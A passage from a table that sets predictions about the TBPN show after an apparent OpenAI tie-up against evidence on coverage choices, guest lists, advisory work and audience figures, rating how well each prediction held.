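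| The hosts would not go easier on OpenAI (Altman) | They led with the Hugging Face breach and covered Apple's lawsuit | Strong on choice of subject, weak on tone |
| Competitors might stop appearing (Axios) | No recognisable guest from Anthropic, Google or xAI in 23 listed episodes | Weak: partial lists and no earlier count |
| The hosts might fill a gap in communications (Shontell) | They advised mainly on marketing Codex and selling to large companies | Moderate: mostly Coogan's word |
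| The show would reach bigger audiences (Lehane) | TBPN gave the same daily figure in June as in April | Weak: the figures are TBPN's own |
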